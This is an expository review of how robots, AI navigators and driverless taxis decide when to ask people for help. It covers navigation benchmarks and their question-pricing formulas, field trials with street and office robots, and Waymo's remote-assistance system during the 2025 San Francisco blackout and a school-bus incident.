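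In a further experiment to measure what asking contributes, the researchers trained the same model with the same rewards but without the ability to ask. Success fell to 33.7% on familiar tasks and 22.4% on harder ones. A program that always knew where the candidate objects were, picked one at random and delivered it without error reached 37.3% and 23.7%. A robot that cannot ask could not exceed that level by driving, seeing or grasping better, because nothing in the home shows which cup the user wants.

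### Frontier models that navigate without asking

For other tasks, the need for help is shrinking fast. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen general models without navigation training. Each model received single images from a forward-facing camera and could use a few basic movement commands. It decided when to look, move and stop, and had nobody to ask for help.

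In continuous versions of two route-following benchmarks, the instruction describes the route, so it leaves out little about what the user wants. On the continuous version of Room-to-Room, success rates ranged from 38.0% to 83.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest. Newer models did much better than their predecessors, with success rising from 46.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 75.7% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 70.7% for Claude Opus 5 to 82.3% for Opus 5.5. A human tester using the same controls reached 94%. On the other benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 89% of episodes and the tester in 83%.

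The models also did well when asked to find any object of a given category, with success rates of up to 91% on one benchmark. Some of the remaining failures were scoring errors. In one case, Opus 5.5 stopped in front of a television that was missing from the benchmark's list of objects. Each test had only 100 episodes and one human tester. Zhou and colleagues also could not rule out that the companies had trained their models on these benchmarks.

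Giving Opus 5.5 a trained program that suggests where to walk next and software that builds a map raised its score on the Room-to-Room test to 88.0%. But when Zhou and colleagues put the four strongest models they tried into two existing fixed workflows, which dictate when to consult the model and what to do with its output, success fell by 4 to 21 points. GPT-5.5 gained 3 and 8 points. AIUTA is also a fixed workflow, so its thresholds and checks might limit a stronger model, but Zhou and colleagues did not test workflows that include questions to a user.

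Zhou and colleagues examined the 18 failures in one run of Opus 5.5 on the Room-to-Room test, using another copy of the model to read the logs. In seven, the navigating model chose the wrong object or branch, often the first plausible one. For example, when an instruction mentioned "the leftmost door", it took the open door in front of it, although another wall also had one. Five failures came from stopping in the wrong place, four from wandering too far during a search, and two from failing to detect that obstacles were blocking the robot.

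The navigator chose to stop in all 18 of these episodes. In 15 of them, its closing message said it couldn't confirm its arrival, as in "I never actually saw a bathroom, so I'm not sure I reached the goal". These would have been natural points to ask a user for help, had one been available. But Zhou and colleagues don't report how often it expressed similar doubts after succeeding. If it did so just as often, a navigator that asked whenever it was in doubt would also have asked in most of the 82 successful episodes.

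Trials on a four-legged robot revealed problems that a user's description of the target would not solve. In one of the 31 trials, the robot turned too early in a doorway and caught its rear, which its camera can't see. In another, a command to turn 90 degrees produced a turn of about 11 degrees, and the model received no feedback about the difference.

### Do better navigators need fewer questions?

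A simple model separates missing skill from missing information. Suppose $n$ objects fit the request equally well, and $s$ is the chance that the navigator can find, recognise and reach whichever one it is looking for. Without asking, it succeeds with probability $s/n$. If one answer identifies the target, it succeeds with probability $s$. The gain is

$$\Delta_{\text{target}}=s\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

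This gain grows with skill. With six pictures, an answer adds 17 percentage points for a navigator with $s=0.2$ and 75 points for one with $s=0.9$. By contrast, directions to a known target can add at most $1-s$, which falls from 80 points to 10 as $s$ rises from 0.2 to 0.9.

The experiments broadly fit this pattern. The weak navigator in VL-LN Bench gained about 5 points from asking, while the navigator in Ask-to-Act, which has ready-made skills for moving and grasping, gained 56 points on familiar tasks. On CoIN-Bench, Sheng and colleagues' GPT-6 Astra navigator also asked more questions than the far weaker AIUTA, but the comparison is loose, partly because the Astra navigator's oracle gave directions too.

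The number of questions needed to identify the target depends on how many candidates there are and how much each answer reveals, so better navigation can't reduce it either. With six equally likely pictures and only yes-or-no answers, even perfect questions take 2.67 rounds on average, whereas one open question about what the picture shows may be enough. A robot that remembers the household could sometimes skip the questions, for example if it has fetched Alice's computer before, but it would still be guessing if Alice had bought a new one.

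The navigator must also notice that it is missing information. In some of the failed episodes with two people in VL-LN Bench, the person navigating saw one object of the right kind, assumed it was the only one and stopped without asking, when the actual target was partly hidden. A navigator that explores more thoroughly would discover more of these ambiguities and so have more reason to ask.

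## Benchmarks that score and price the questions themselves

A success rate measures an agent's questioning and navigation together. An agent can ask the right question and still drive past its target, or learn nothing from the user and find the target by luck. It can also succeed with little skill by asking for directions until it arrives. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, each answer about the route draws on the next 4 metres of the shortest path. Their own navigator travels about 24 metres per episode, so six such answers could guide it nearly all the way, and a plain success rate would still count the episode as a full success.

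The simplest remedy is a cap. The navigator in *ProCompNav* (2026), which compares the candidates it has found to work out what to ask, gets at most four questions per episode on CoIN-Bench. Below the cap every question is free, and a request for directions counts the same as a request for a yes or no. Cao and colleagues set a separate cap for each type of question in some of their tests. They also divide the gain in success by the average number of questions:

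$$\text{MSP}=\frac{\text{SR}-\text{SR}_{\text{no dialogue}}}{\text{average number of questions}}$$

A navigator that succeeds in 40% of episodes alone and in 52% when it asks an average of 1.5 questions per episode gains 8 percentage points per question. But this ratio favours agents that rarely ask. If an agent asks one question in a hundred episodes and that question turns a failure into a success, it gains 100 points per question, although its success rate rises by only one point.

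QAsk-Nav (2026) tests an agent's questions without having it navigate, and a 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues gives each type of question its own penalty.

### QAsk-Nav: questions without driving

Several of the AIUTA researchers built QAsk-Nav, described in *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*. They wanted to separate the two skills and to make testing faster, since a single simulated navigation episode can take up to five minutes.

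The model under test gets a description of a target and then sees images one at a time, each showing an object of the target's category. For each image, the model must decide whether the object is the target, and it can first question an oracle that has a photograph of the target. The target always comes last, and a wrong decision ends the episode. To make the distractors hard to tell apart, the team used an image-editing program to change one to five details of an original photograph, such as the colour of a sofa or the plant beside it. The test set has about 400 episodes with nearly five images each. Three models serve as the oracle, and the scores are averaged over all three.

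| Model | Success | Finish rate | Questions per image | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 13.2 |
| Light-CoNav | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| AIUTA | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 177.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.08 | 0.003 | 2.74 | 1.7 |

The team trained its own model, Light-CoNav, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 16,000 examples of comparing an image with a description. It first learned to explain its reasoning and choose between "not the target", "unsure" and "the target", and then to ask a question when unsure. AIUTA ran without its navigation part and with a smaller language model than in its original test.

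Success here means the share of correct decisions in an episode, so it isn't comparable with the success rates of navigation tests. It is also easy to exploit. Because the target comes last, a program that always answered "no" would be wrong only about the final image and would score roughly 0.8, more than any model in the table except Gemini-3-flash. The finish rate, the share of episodes without a mistake, is the better measure because such a program would score zero on it.

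The benchmark treats fewer questions as better, but the number of questions alone is a poor measure of their quality. Gemini-3-flash asks almost five times as often as Light-CoNav and makes far fewer mistakes, while the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B asks the most and almost never finishes an episode.

### Deciding instead of asking

Each target has descriptions at six levels of detail. These are the success scores for each level, with one of the benchmark's targets as the example:

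| Description | Example | AIUTA | Light-CoNav | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Statue | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Category and colour | Dark bronze statue | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Colour and feature | Dark bronze statue of Big Ben | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Surroundings | Statue on a shelf by a potted plant | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Colour and surroundings | Dark bronze statue on a shelf by a plant | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
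| All of these | Dark bronze Big Ben statue on a shelf by a plant | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Light-CoNav and Qwen3-VL-30B almost always fail when the description is only a category, which is when questions are most necessary. The team found that both tend to decide immediately instead of asking. A model that correctly rejected even the first image would earn part of the score, so Qwen3-VL-30B's score of 0.02 means it accepted the first look-alike nearly every time. Every statue fits the word "statue", so a model that only checks whether the words fit the image will not detect the ambiguity.

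Light-CoNav's training may have strengthened this habit. Most of its training examples came from checking whether a description matches an image, and few of those examples contained a question. But Qwen3-VL-30B did slightly worse without that training. Instructions don't seem to fix the problem either, because Light-CoNav's published prompt includes advice to ask questions early when the description is very short.

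AIUTA, by contrast, gets worse as the description gets longer. This may be because its scoring rule accepts a candidate that fits the known facts well enough, and a look-alike with one altered detail still fits most of a long description.

Gemini-3-flash averages 0.93 over all the levels, which it could not do if it scored as poorly as the smaller models when given only a category. So a strong model can detect that "statue" alone is not enough information. Google released Gemini-3-flash in December 2025, and its score leaves the benchmark little room to measure improvement in newer models.

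The team also checked the simulated answers by having people answer Gemini-3-flash's questions. With the fullest descriptions, the model scored 0.94 with human answers and 0.96 with simulated ones, and the team reports similar agreement at the other levels. The check is less informative about weaker models, which may word their questions badly or misread an answer that Gemini-3-flash would understand.

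### A small difference in full navigation

The team then tested Light-CoNav and AIUTA as complete navigators on CoIN-Bench's episodes, with the fullest type of description and a better simulated user:

| Target's category | AIUTA | Light-CoNav |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Seen under another name | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| New | 7.8% | 9.6% |

With the same type of description, Light-CoNav had finished 54% of the image episodes and AIUTA 13%. In full navigation, Light-CoNav found the target in about 196 of 1,649 episodes and AIUTA in about 176, a difference that could be due to chance. Both asked between 1.3 and 1.7 questions per episode. Light-CoNav's clearest advantage is speed. It takes 2.5 seconds per interaction, while this version of AIUTA takes 186.

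Both agents use VLFM to explore, so they have the same trouble finding objects at all. The objects in the scanned homes also differ from one another more than the edited photographs do, so AIUTA's weakness with near-identical objects matters less. Because the episodes start with the fullest description, they never test the case in which Light-CoNav fails to ask.

Better descriptions helped more than changing the agent. Five people compared the benchmark's old and new descriptions and marked 53% of the old ones and 6% of the new ones as wrong or imprecise. With the new descriptions, Light-CoNav's success rose by 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points in the three groups. AIUTA improved by 0.5 to 3.0 points, but part of its gain may come from having a description at all. Its earlier figures match those from its original test, in which it started with only a category.

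### Prices from written directions

QAsk-Nav counts questions but gives them all the same weight. Zhao and colleagues instead penalize each question according to how much its answer usually reveals. They distinguish four types of question and derive the penalties from texts that people wrote for other purposes, including Room-to-Room's route instructions, CVDN's dialogues and descriptions of objects.

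They took 3,677 texts from each of five datasets and had a language model with 4 billion parameters mark the clues in them, such as a colour, the name of a room or a turn. The model rated how important each clue was, estimated how much it would reduce uncertainty, and ranked the clues in each text. Each kind of clue $c$ then received a score:

$$U_c=\lambda_1\bar{s}_c+\lambda_2h_c+\lambda_3r_c$$

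Here $\bar{s}_c$ is the average importance, $h_c$ is the share of mentions that the model marked as highly informative, and $r_c$ is the share of texts in which this clue ranked first. The weights $\lambda$ determine how much each part counts. Zhao and colleagues averaged these scores over the clues that belong to each type of question, giving common clues more weight, and rescaled the averages to get the prices:

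| Question about | Example | Price $w$ | Success counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | What colour is the laptop? | 0.182 | 0.83 |
| Region | Which room is it in? | 0.162 | 0.85 |
| Route | Which way is the study? | 0.240 | 0.79 |
| Confirmation | Is this the right laptop? | 0.103 | 0.90 |

The ranking depends partly on how the clues were grouped. Clues to the target's identity were the most informative, rated high in 90% of mentions, compared with 60% for directions. Questions about appearance still cost less than questions about the route, because the appearance group includes both identity and weaker clues such as colour, which was rated high in only 13% of mentions.

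The last column of the table comes from the weighted success rate. A successful episode counts as

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\Big)$$

where the sum covers every question in the episode, and a failed episode counts as zero. Suppose the agent asks which room the laptop is in, asks for the way at a junction, and finally asks whether the laptop in front of it is the right one. The prices add up to 0.162 + 0.240 + 0.103 = 0.505, so the success counts as about 0.60. If it had to check a second laptop, it would count as 0.54. An agent that asked for the route six times and nothing else would get 0.24.

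Under this formula, a question improves the score only if it raises the agent's chance of success from $p$ to more than $p\,e^{w}$. If the agent has a 40% chance without help, a route question must raise it to at least 51%. If the chance is already above 79%, a route question cannot improve the score, because even certain success would count as only 0.79. A navigator as strong as the one that followed 86 of 100 routes alone would therefore lower its score by asking for the way in every episode, even if it then never failed.

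These results depend heavily on the absolute size of the prices. If every price doubled, the laptop episode would count as 0.36 instead of 0.60. The texts may be evidence that directions reveal more than a yes or no, but they can't determine how much a direction should lower the success score. That depends on the range to which Zhao and colleagues rescaled the scores, and their appendix on the prices gives neither this range nor the weights $\lambda$. The informativeness ratings are also one model's judgements of written text, not measurements of how much a clue helped a navigator.

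### Fewer questions, similar success

The benchmark has 22,905 episodes in 262 simulated scenes, with an average of ten distractors each. The tests used 500 of the episodes. An episode starts with a request such as "Find a laptop", and the main measure of success requires the agent to end within 1.5 metres of the right object.

Zhao and colleagues' own navigator, TANDEM, uses a vision-language model to decide whether to move in one of eight directions, ask a question or stop. A second step picks the exact spot to walk to. TANDEM keeps written notes on where it has been and what the oracle has told it, and each prompt includes the prices of questions and the number left.

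Four existing navigators were tested with the same oracle, first with free questioning and then under TANDEM's rules. The navigator labeled COIN in these tests comes from Taioli and colleagues, who built AIUTA.

| Navigator | Free: questions | Free: success | Free: weighted | Limited: questions | Limited: success | Limited: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 8.25 | 26.7% | 6.4% | 3.44 | 26.0% | 15.9% |
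| COIN | 9.06 | 18.6% | 3.7% | 2.61 | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| MapGPT | 8.87 | 15.9% | 3.6% | 3.28 | 16.5% | 10.2% |
| NavGPT | 9.02 | 14.8% | 3.1% | 3.21 | 14.3% | 8.9% |

GTA, MapGPT and NavGPT asked less than half as many questions and succeeded about as often, so most of the questions they dropped had been useless. COIN's success rate fell by 5.6 points. It went from asking 3.58 questions about the route per episode to asking none, while the other three still asked about one. This suggests that COIN did worse because it no longer got directions, though it also asked fewer questions of the other types.

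COIN's weighted score more than doubled even though its success fell, because the penalty for questions fell by more. Someone who mainly wants the laptop found might prefer the version the benchmark ranks lower, since it succeeded more often.

The comparison doesn't show that the prices caused the improvement. TANDEM's rules also discourage repeated questions and include advice to the navigator on when each type is useful, and these changes might have had the same effect on their own. Zhao and colleagues report no run with equal prices or with the prices hidden.

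TANDEM succeeded in 35.3% of episodes and asked 3.57 questions on average. Its success fell to 28.0% without its written notes on the space. It fell to 20.0% without questions, even though that version received a full description of the target at the start. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even complete information about the target can't replace questions along the way.

Part of that 15-point difference may come from continuous feedback that a person pointing down a corridor wouldn't give. According to the published prompt, after an answer about the route, the control program keeps reporting whether TANDEM is getting closer and whether the target is near enough for it to stop. The version without questions loses this feedback along with the directions and confirmations. It also stops after 17 metres on average instead of 24, which Zhao and colleagues describe as giving up the search too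 early.

They also tested TANDEM on CVDN, where it made 8.50 metres of goal progress in the unseen test houses, compared with NaviLLM's 7.90. They don't say whether TANDEM could ask new questions there, so the comparison may not be fair.

### When and where TANDEM asks

TANDEM asks about appearance and region mostly in the first 30% to 40% of an episode. It asks confirmation questions most often near the 80% mark, when it has usually reached the right area, with a smaller peak at about 30%, when it checks objects in the wrong rooms. It asks about the route throughout the episode, mostly in long corridors, at junctions and at dead ends, with only 7% of these questions inside closed rooms. It requests a route outright in only a tenth of its route questions and asks where the target's room is in most of them.

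TANDEM asks 5.33 questions per hard episode, compared with 2.32 per easy one. Confirmations account for most of the increase, rising from 0.05 to 2.60 per episode, because hard episodes contain more distractors to check. Questions about the route rise only from 1.05 to 1.56.

Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that TANDEM asks when it is most uncertain, but the prompt specifies much of the pattern. The model is supposed to ask about appearance or region by its second step and about both by its fifth. It should ask for the way at junctions where several directions look plausible, and for confirmation as soon as a visible object might be the target. It doesn't follow all of these instructions, since it asks about appearance in only about a fifth of episodes. Another rule triggers a route question if the agent is still far from the goal after moving for several steps, but a robot in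 an unfamiliar home would not know its distance from the goal.

A comparison of seven models in TANDEM's role also suggests that the script largely determines the number of questions. Success ranged from 17.8% with InternVL3.5-4B to 41.6% with GPT-5.4, but the average number of questions ranged only from 3.2 to 3.8. If the models judged their own need for help, the number of questions would probably differ more between weak and strong models, at least for questions about the route.

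Zhao and colleagues estimated the value of the route answers by comparing the area TANDEM explored before a route question with the area it explored over a similar stretch afterwards. The area shrank by 21.9% on easy episodes and by 47.5% on hard ones. The answers may not account for all of this drop, because an agent that asks when it is lost may well have wandered more than usual just before, and would often wander less afterwards even without an answer.

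### An unexplained score for asking nothing

By the formula, an agent that asks no questions should have a weighted success rate equal to its plain success rate. The published results for TANDEM without questions don't fit this:

| Version | Success within 1.5 m | Weighted | Success within 3 m | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANDEM | 35.3% | 21.4% | 66.5% | 40.8% |
| TANDEM without questions | 20.0% | 14.2% | 49.2% | 34.2% |

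Zhao and colleagues repeat in the appendix that the two rates are equal when the agent asks nothing, but they don't explain the lower figures. They may have penalized this version for the description it received at the start. The penalty for one question about appearance and one about the region would reduce a success to $e^{-(0.182+0.162)}\approx 0.71$, which is the ratio of 14.2 to 20.0. At 3 metres the ratio is 0.70, so the explanation fits closely but not exactly, and they mention no such penalty in the paper.

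The difference affects the main claim. If the formula were applied as written, TANDEM's advantage from asking at 1.5 metres would shrink from 7.2 points to 1.4. At 3 metres, the version without questions would score higher, 49.2% to 40.8%. Whether the benefit of TANDEM's questions outweighs the penalty for asking them therefore depends on a deduction that nobody has explained.

A penalty for the description would be reasonable in itself, because somebody has to write it. When Taioli and colleagues introduced their task, they argued that giving a detailed description in advance can be demanding for people. A navigator that starts from "Find a laptop" and asks two questions may require less work from its user than one that needs the details first.

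### Information revealed and effort required

Zhao and colleagues set higher prices for more informative answers because they want to measure how well an agent navigates by itself. The prices suit that purpose, since an agent that gets the route from the oracle has shown less skill than one that gets only a yes or no. But they don't match the effort each answer takes a person. "Down the hall on the left" is the highest-priced kind of answer in the benchmark, yet the owner of the home can give it in a few seconds without thinking. To confirm a candidate, the lowest-priced kind, she may have to stop what she is doing and look at an image from the robot's camera. TANDEM asks most of its confirmation questions late in the search, when she may have turned to something else, and it asks two or three of them on hard episodes.

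The weighted score also leaves out questions asked in failed episodes, because a failure scores zero however many questions the robot asks. For the person, answering several questions for a robot that never finds the laptop is probably the worst outcome. TANDEM fails in 65% of its episodes by the 1.5-metre standard, so the score leaves out any questions it asks in those episodes. Subtracting a penalty for each question in every episode, as the reward in Just Ask does, would count them.

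Neither benchmark measures how much people mind being asked, but QAsk-Nav does report how long they took to answer, usually 4 to 15 seconds. At that rate, TANDEM's questions would take a person 14 to 54 seconds per episode, and the 8.25 questions that GTA asked when it had no question limit would take between half a minute and two minutes. The people tested were sitting at a screen with the target's photograph in front of them, so these times leave out the interruption and the effort of remembering what the object looks like.

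## Field evidence: robots and driverless cars that ask real people

In most of the experiments so far, the helpers answer at once and have nothing else to do. Even in KnowNo's trials with physical robots, a person was on hand for every question. A robot on a street or in an office has to find somebody first, and that person may be busy, walk away or be wrong. Evidence about these encounters comes from a few research robots and, on a much larger scale, from driverless taxis whose operators employ staff to answer the cars' questions.

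### Asking the way across Munich

Martin Buss and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a robot called the Autonomous City Explorer (ACE). They sent it from the university to Marienplatz, the city's central square, about 1.5 kilometres away. It had no map or GPS, so it had to ask passers-by for directions.

Popular Science's *Robot of the Week* (2009) describes how the robot ACE asked people for directions. ACE recognised people by their movement and upright posture, turned its touchscreen face towards them and asked for help. Anyone willing to help touched the screen. ACE then asked them to point the right way, and software worked out the direction from their posture.

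ACE's journey took about five hours and involved 38 people, according to *Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions* (2009). A person would walk the distance in about 20 minutes. ACE made good progress until it reached a busy pedestrian area, where 21 onlookers stopped to look at and talk to it. This delay would not lower its SPL score, which doesn't measure time.

ACE averaged about one encounter every 40 metres. A pointing arm gives a direction but no distance or later turns, so a robot that relies on pointing has to ask often. The run shows that a robot can cross part of a city this way. It can't show when a question is worth asking, because it was a single run by a robot that could not navigate without asking.

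*Robots asking for directions* (Weiss et al., 2010) describes a field trial of how willing passers-by are to help a robot, ACE. People could answer by pointing or by marking the goal on a still image on the touchscreen. If they marked the image, the robot didn't have to interpret a pointing gesture.

Trials of its successor, IURO, give a rough estimate of how often an encounter leads to directions. In six runs in the centre of Munich, totalling more than 24 hours, the robot interacted with about 100 pedestrians (Weiss et al., 2015). Of these interactions, 36 included a full dialogue about the route, or about one every 40 minutes. The others also took time, though they weren't necessarily refusals, since some people may only have wanted to look at the robot.

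This makes asking less worthwhile. In the two-door example, asking the perfect helper saved 4 but took 3. If only 36% of attempts produce an answer, an attempt saves 1.44 on average, so asking is no longer worthwhile unless a failed attempt takes much less time than a successful one.

Both robots were also a novelty. People may not stop for a robot they pass every day, so a common delivery robot might get less help than these two did.

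People's answers vary in form. *I Can't Help Myself!* (Liang, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) examines how strangers respond when a robot asks for directions. The responses included geometric information, such as distances and angles, and topological information, meaning which places connect to which. A navigator trained on one style of directions, such as the scripted commands in VNLA, would have trouble with much of this information.

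### Helpers who have work to do

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBot robots did errands in an office building and asked the people who worked there for help. These people benefited from the robots' services, so they had more reason to help than a passer-by. But they were not the robots' supervisors, and the robots had to go and find them.

Stephanie Rosenthal, Joydeep Biswas and Manuela Veloso developed this approach, which they called symbiotic autonomy. An early experiment measured how available the occupants of one floor were and how willing they were to help. According to *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans*, they were willing to help with all three tasks the robot needed help with, however large the request.

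The harder problem is that nobody may be where the robot needs help. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso consider robots that need somebody to press a lift button or make coffee in the kitchen. If the place is empty, the robot can wait there or travel to an office and bring a person back. When planning, it has to weigh the waiting time against the time needed to find someone and the interruption to that person's work.

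Suppose the robot would wait six minutes on average for a person to pass the lift. The nearest office is two minutes away, and somebody there is free half the time. The round trip takes four minutes, and half the time the robot returns alone and has to wait anyway. Going to the office therefore takes seven minutes on average, so the robot should stay at the lift.

If somebody in the office is free nine times out of ten, fetching help takes 4.6 minutes on average and saves the robot 1.4 minutes. But the office worker spends about four minutes walking to the lift and back, while a person at the lift would spend only seconds helping. Fetching somebody is therefore worthwhile only if the robot's time is worth much more than the worker's. Simulated helpers have no position in the building, so the benchmarks don't test this choice.

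When a robot works in the same building for months, its earlier requests also affect how people respond to the next one. Researchers have since modelled people's responses using each person's general helpfulness, how busy they are, and how often the robot has been asking. They learned the model from data from an online study, which is weaker evidence than the behaviour of real office workers with deadlines.

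Sometimes the robot asks for help from the person it is guiding. In 2026, researchers at Binghamton University tested a robotic guide dog with seven legally blind people. The robot talks with its user about which route to take. The user may not know the building, but she knows whether she prefers a shorter or an easier route, and she has a strong interest in answering. Seven people are enough to find out whether such a conversation is workable, but too few to measure how much it improves navigation.

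### What a driverless taxi asks

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs by far the largest system covered here in which machines ask people questions. Staff called remote assistants work in operations centres and answer questions from the company's driverless cars.

In *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo gives the example of a construction site with unusually arranged cones, where the car may ask a human assistant which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras, and look at a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. Unlike the user in the "Find the picture" test, the assistant has access to the navigator's view.

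An assistant can reply that a lane is closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, draw a path for it to consider. The car checks the reply against its own sensors and decides what to do.

Waymo gave more detail in a letter of 17 February 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. Each request goes to the next available assistant certified to answer it, not to someone watching that particular car, and a reply takes seconds on average. In one case, a car delayed taking the path an assistant had suggested because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

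The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. It also says a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard. By the reasoning of the two-door example, such a question has little value, but it does little harm while assistants are available.

Waymo's assistants cannot drive the car, except with a tool that specially trained staff could use to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Markey's office.

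Advice is sometimes not enough. During a shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026).

Critics dispute the distinction between advising and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that the assistants are drivers in a very real sense, even though they don't fully control the cars remotely. How far this is true depends on how a car uses an answer and what it does when none comes.

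### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car also asks a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

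Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, this sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | First traffic lights fail; the cars cross without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
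| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the taxi service |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but some that had asked for confirmation waited there until an assistant replied, which added to the congestion. These waits qualify Waymo's general account that its cars mostly answer their own questions.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. The company recorded 1,593 stops there that lasted two minutes or more and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights and that some had ordinary causes, such as traffic. It did not say how many cars were waiting for an answer, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the disruption came from the cars' questions.

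San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) summarised a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. It reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is more than the number of robotaxis in the area, so it probably counted stops rather than cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which fits Waymo's statement that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

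That percentage does not account for how long cars blocked the road before driving on. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. According to the SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The surge also delayed people who needed to reach Waymo. The city's emergency dispatchers called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Sam Cooper of Waymo told the hearing that the company "did not perform well in that regard".

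### When many cars ask at once

Such a backlog can form quickly. If the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait when 80 requests arrive each minute. At 105 a minute, only 5% more than the assistants can handle, the queue grows by five cars every minute, even though they work as fast and as accurately as before. After 40 minutes the queue holds 200 cars, and a car that joins it waits two minutes.

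Cars waiting for help can lengthen the queue, because they hold up traffic and create new situations in which other cars may need help. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one car might have to move before the next could. It warns that assistance may handle this badly if it treats each car separately.

Each car may still have been right to ask, judged by the usual waiting time. The rule from decision theory needs an extra term when waiting is harmful:

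$$V(q) > c + kW$$

Here $V(q)$ is the value of the answer, $c$ the penalty for using the assistant's time, $W$ the expected wait in minutes and $k$ the penalty for each minute at the junction. If a confirmation has $V(q) = 2$, with $c = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, the car should ask when the expected wait is under 1.5 minutes and otherwise decide alone. If the car also blocks the cars behind it, $k$ is higher and the limit is shorter.

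A car can't work out $W$ from its own cameras. It also needs the number of other cars asking for help, which is available only at the fleet level. None of the asking policies in the simulation experiments takes this number as an input, because each simulated navigator has its own helper.

The cars also kept sending nearly the same question. Once it is clear that a district has lost power, a dark traffic light there is no longer surprising. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there that context and reduces the number of requests. This shares one answer across the fleet, much as SAIN reuses answers within one search. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights, so that staff can react sooner.

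These changes shift decisions from the assistants to the cars. Whether this is safe depends on how often an assistant used to stop a car from making a mistake. Markey's office had asked for the share of requests in which human input changed the car's plan, but Waymo treated such figures as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the confirmations were a valuable check or mostly a formality.

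Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told the senator in its own letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of cars available to passengers. The last measure limits the number of questions without changing when a car asks for help.

Philip Koopman, the critic quoted above and a Carnegie Mellon emeritus professor, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That distinction is hard to maintain if the cars' software determines when they ask for help and whether they can move without a reply.

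A larger disaster could also cut the connection between the cars and their assistants completely. The same power cut disrupted mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of stopped cars after an earthquake or flood. Waymo says its cars can pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. That is sensible for one car, but a gridlocked street may have no space to pull over.

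### A wrong answer at a school bus

The best documented case of a wrong answer comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a driverless car that stopped and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. No crash occurred.

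The car was acting correctly before it asked for help, and the answer led it to make a mistake. Waymo guards against bad advice by letting the car reject it. The car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way. But it asks about a signal because it isn't sure what it has detected, so it may have little to check the answer against.

The car could still take the stakes into account. Suppose it puts the probability that the bus's signals are active at 0.9, and the assistant is right 99% of the time. If the assistant answers "No", the probability that they are active is still about 0.08. If passing a bus with active signals is a thousand times worse than waiting needlessly, the car should stay where it is. With these numbers, a single "No" would justify driving on only if assistants were wrong less than about once in 9,000 answers. A car could instead ask a second assistant,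 or accept "Yes" at once and require confirmation of "No".

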